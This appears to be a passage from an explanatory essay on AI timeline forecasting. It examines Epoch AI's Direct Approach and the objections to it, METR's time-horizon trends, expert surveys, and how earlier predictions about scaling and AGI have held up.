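Nobody had measured the slowdown factor, so Barnett and Besiroglu asked their colleagues. From the 15th to the 85th percentile, the combined guesses ran from about 10 to 289 for the factor, and from about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length a model must sustain. At the midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, 53 and about 21,000 tokens, training would take roughly 10³⁴ operations, a billion times more than the largest training runs of the time.

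If the two guesses are independent, the middle 80 per cent of the distribution around that figure runs from about 10²⁵ to 10⁴³ operations, a range of about 18 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised an earlier forecast, Ajeya Cotra's *Bio Anchors*, for spanning more than 20. Cotra had estimated the computation from biology, for instance from what a human brain does. The Direct Approach uses a measured curve instead and is hardly more precise, but experiments could narrow its guesses.

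Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound because a model can be competent without imitating people. A program can play Go very well without playing like a person. A model might do useful science long before it could reproduce every habit of a human author, and developers might find a more efficient method than imitating text. They call the bound soft, which Epoch AI explains to mean that, for a given set of inputs, we can be reasonably confident the true requirement is no higher.

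Epoch AI then built an interactive model that combined the requirement with projections of spending, chips and algorithms. To turn the requirement from a bound into something more like a central estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of orders of magnitude between it and 10²⁵ by five-sevenths, so 10³² operations became 10³⁰. That factor is a judgement, not derived from a scaling law. With the default settings, the median date for transformative AI was 2029, with a 10 per cent chance by 2025 and a 90 per cent chance by 2084. The model lists 306 for a constant that Hoffmann and colleagues put at 406.4, a change that would by itself more than halve the computation needed for a given loss. Epoch AI said the output was not its authors' overall view of when such AI would arrive.

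Liu's essay uses the same framework to conclude that the first AGI will almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT. With a slowdown factor of 10, GPT-4's writing should pass as human for about 150 words. A 4,000-word paper is 27 times longer and would take about two billion times more computation, which Liu estimated would cost around 200 years of the whole world's economic output. Epoch AI, which got a median date of 2029 from the same method, let prices, algorithms and the slowdown factor vary, while Liu held all three fixed.

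### Objections to the Direct Approach

The slowdown factor is the weakest input. Liu tried to estimate it from *Human or Not?*, an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether they had been talking to a person or a machine. Players guessed correctly 60 to 70 per cent of the time, which implies a factor of about 5 to 14, well below the 53 that Epoch AI used. For a paper-length text, using 10 instead of 53 raises the computation about 50,000 times. But this measurement is very rough, because the game mixed several models and only GPT-4 had a usable estimate of its training computation.

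A constant slowdown factor may also be the wrong way to describe human judges. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) objects that judges who knew they were slow could correct for it, and suggests that people instead misread some of the evidence. The review, which is favourable overall, also points out that a model might be nearly perfect except for an occasional giveaway, such as the malformed hands that some image generators draw. Two models with the same average loss can therefore differ in how easy they are to identify. If an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token came from tiny differences everywhere, a judge with a slowdown factor of 53 would need about 12,000 tokens to identify the model. If it came from one glaring mistake of 10 nats in every thousand tokens, the same judge would probably catch it on the first or second page.

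The extrapolation is also very long. The equally good curves that Mlodozeniec and Frei compared already disagreed widely at 300 times the largest measured budget. The Direct Approach, with its central guesses, extrapolates a billion times beyond the largest runs of its day. It requires a loss about 0.006 nats above the floor, but two published fits to the same data differ by 0.13 nats on where the floor is, so a developer who reached the target could not confirm it from the measured loss.

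In 2024, the research organisation Convergence Analysis tested how sensitive the forecast was. Reasonable changes to the two guesses led to quite different predictions. Using the re-fitted constants made the predicted date of transformative AI earlier, as expected, because they reduce the 10³⁴ operations to less than 10³².

The forecast also assumes there will be enough text to train on. At 10³⁴ operations, the 2022 formula requires more than 10¹⁸ tokens, around 100,000 times as many as Llama 3 had. If nobody can supply them, that training run can't happen, and the curve doesn't predict how well a model would perform if a developer spent the same money training it on less text.

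A more basic problem is that a model might pass as human without being able to do science. Hoffmann and colleagues measured loss on general text, most of which is not about science, so the loss could keep falling because a model got better at predicting product listings. A judge who sees only a paper also can't tell whether anybody ran the experiment it reports. The review raises a related doubt about the mathematics, which treats language as a process whose past is a fair sample of everything it will produce. A paper reporting a new discovery could easily be an exception. If these doubts are right, the estimate is not an upper bound on anything that matters for the economy, though it might still bound the compute needed to produce convincing text.

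Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledged that nobody had tested their method. They proposed testing it first on noughts and crosses, chess and Go, by comparing the calculated bound for each game with the computation that systems had needed. This would show how loose the bound tends to be, at least where the rules are fixed and winning is easy to define.

### Extrapolating abilities instead of loss

Other forecasters extrapolate trends in what models can do instead of trends in loss. Epoch AI estimates that its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The index is good evidence that progress hasn't slowed, but its scale comes from comparing models with one another, so no value on it marks human-level ability. If the trend continues, the best model will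 score about 195 in late 2028, but we couldn't tell from that score what the model could do.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to interpret, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR later corrected its modelling, which cut the figures for recent models by up to a fifth.

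The forecast depends heavily on which trend is used. Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 170 hours takes 3.4 doublings, or ten months at the faster rate and 22 at the slower one. In May 2026, METR listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to build, and METR has to pay skilled people to attempt them.

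A 50% success rate is far below what most employers would accept. The tasks come mainly from software and have results that a program can check, and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning on this kind of work. The horizon could therefore reach a month in programming while staying much shorter in other fields.

Both trends measure ability directly, whereas the Direct Approach has to infer it from loss. This is an important advantage, but it also means that the trends give little support to the argument from scaling laws, because they reflect the effects of every change developers made, from better data to longer reasoning. If the trends continue to the human level, the extrapolations will have been correct, but that won't show that falling pretraining loss was responsible.

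### What experts were asked

Surveys of experts seem to conflict because they ask different questions. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked AI researchers how likely it was that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and 76 per cent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Their answers address premise 4 almost directly, but they depend on what each respondent counted as a current approach.

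The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when AGI would arrive by any route. It defined AGI as an AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, was 2047.

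The majority answers in the two surveys are compatible, since a researcher could expect AGI around mid-century from methods that nobody has invented yet. Neither answer is strong evidence, and the institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### How earlier predictions have fared

Earlier forecasts have missed in both directions. Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of Cotra's forecast moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that even 2043 now feels late. The scenario *AI 2027* described very rapid progress, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that quantitative measures advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The annual review *2025 in AI predictions* finds that most of the predictions it checked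 overestimated AI capabilities in 2025, but warns that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to publish near-term predictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known sceptical prediction in a 2024 post on AI as Normal Technology, where they saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". They argued that scaling laws predict perplexity, while users care about new abilities, and no law governs when those appear. They also observed that a trend can stop without warning. Processor clock speeds rose for decades until manufacturers decided in the 2000s that further increases weren't worthwhile, and airliners stopped getting faster because airlines preferred to save fuel. They expected similar business reasons to limit model size, since each company's largest model was no longer its best and customers wanted cheaper models.

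Much of this looks right in hindsight. The blog post *19th December 2024* (2024) summarises a follow-up by the pair and Benedikt Ströbl, which said the new conventional wisdom was that model scaling was dead and longer reasoning would replace it. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people two months later, and GPT-5 was more useful despite a smaller training run. But Transformer argued in 2025 that the race to scale pretraining wasn't over, and the pause had practical causes as well as technical ones.

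One of their supporting reasons is weaker now than when they gave it. They leaned toward the view that language models can do little beyond what their training data contain, and cited poor results on benchmarks that test learning new skills. Models have since done very well on the best-known tests of that kind, including games with secret rules, although it remains unclear how much targeted practice contributed.

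In a May 2026 post on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues conceded that there was "mounting evidence" that AI agents could work for very long periods on certain kinds of task. They were responding to Google's claim that a team of agents had written an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They were unconvinced by that claim because the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, Google had not published the code, and nobody had checked whether the agents had copied parts of the many student operating systems available online. Even without copying, they wrote, patterns memorised from such projects might have made the task fairly easy.

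Narayanan and Kapoor's original prediction may never get a proper test, because it concerns scaling alone and no leading developer has relied on scaling alone since 2024. If AGI arrives through a mixture of larger models, reinforcement learning and methods still to come, they can say they were right, but so can anyone who counts all of those as scaling.
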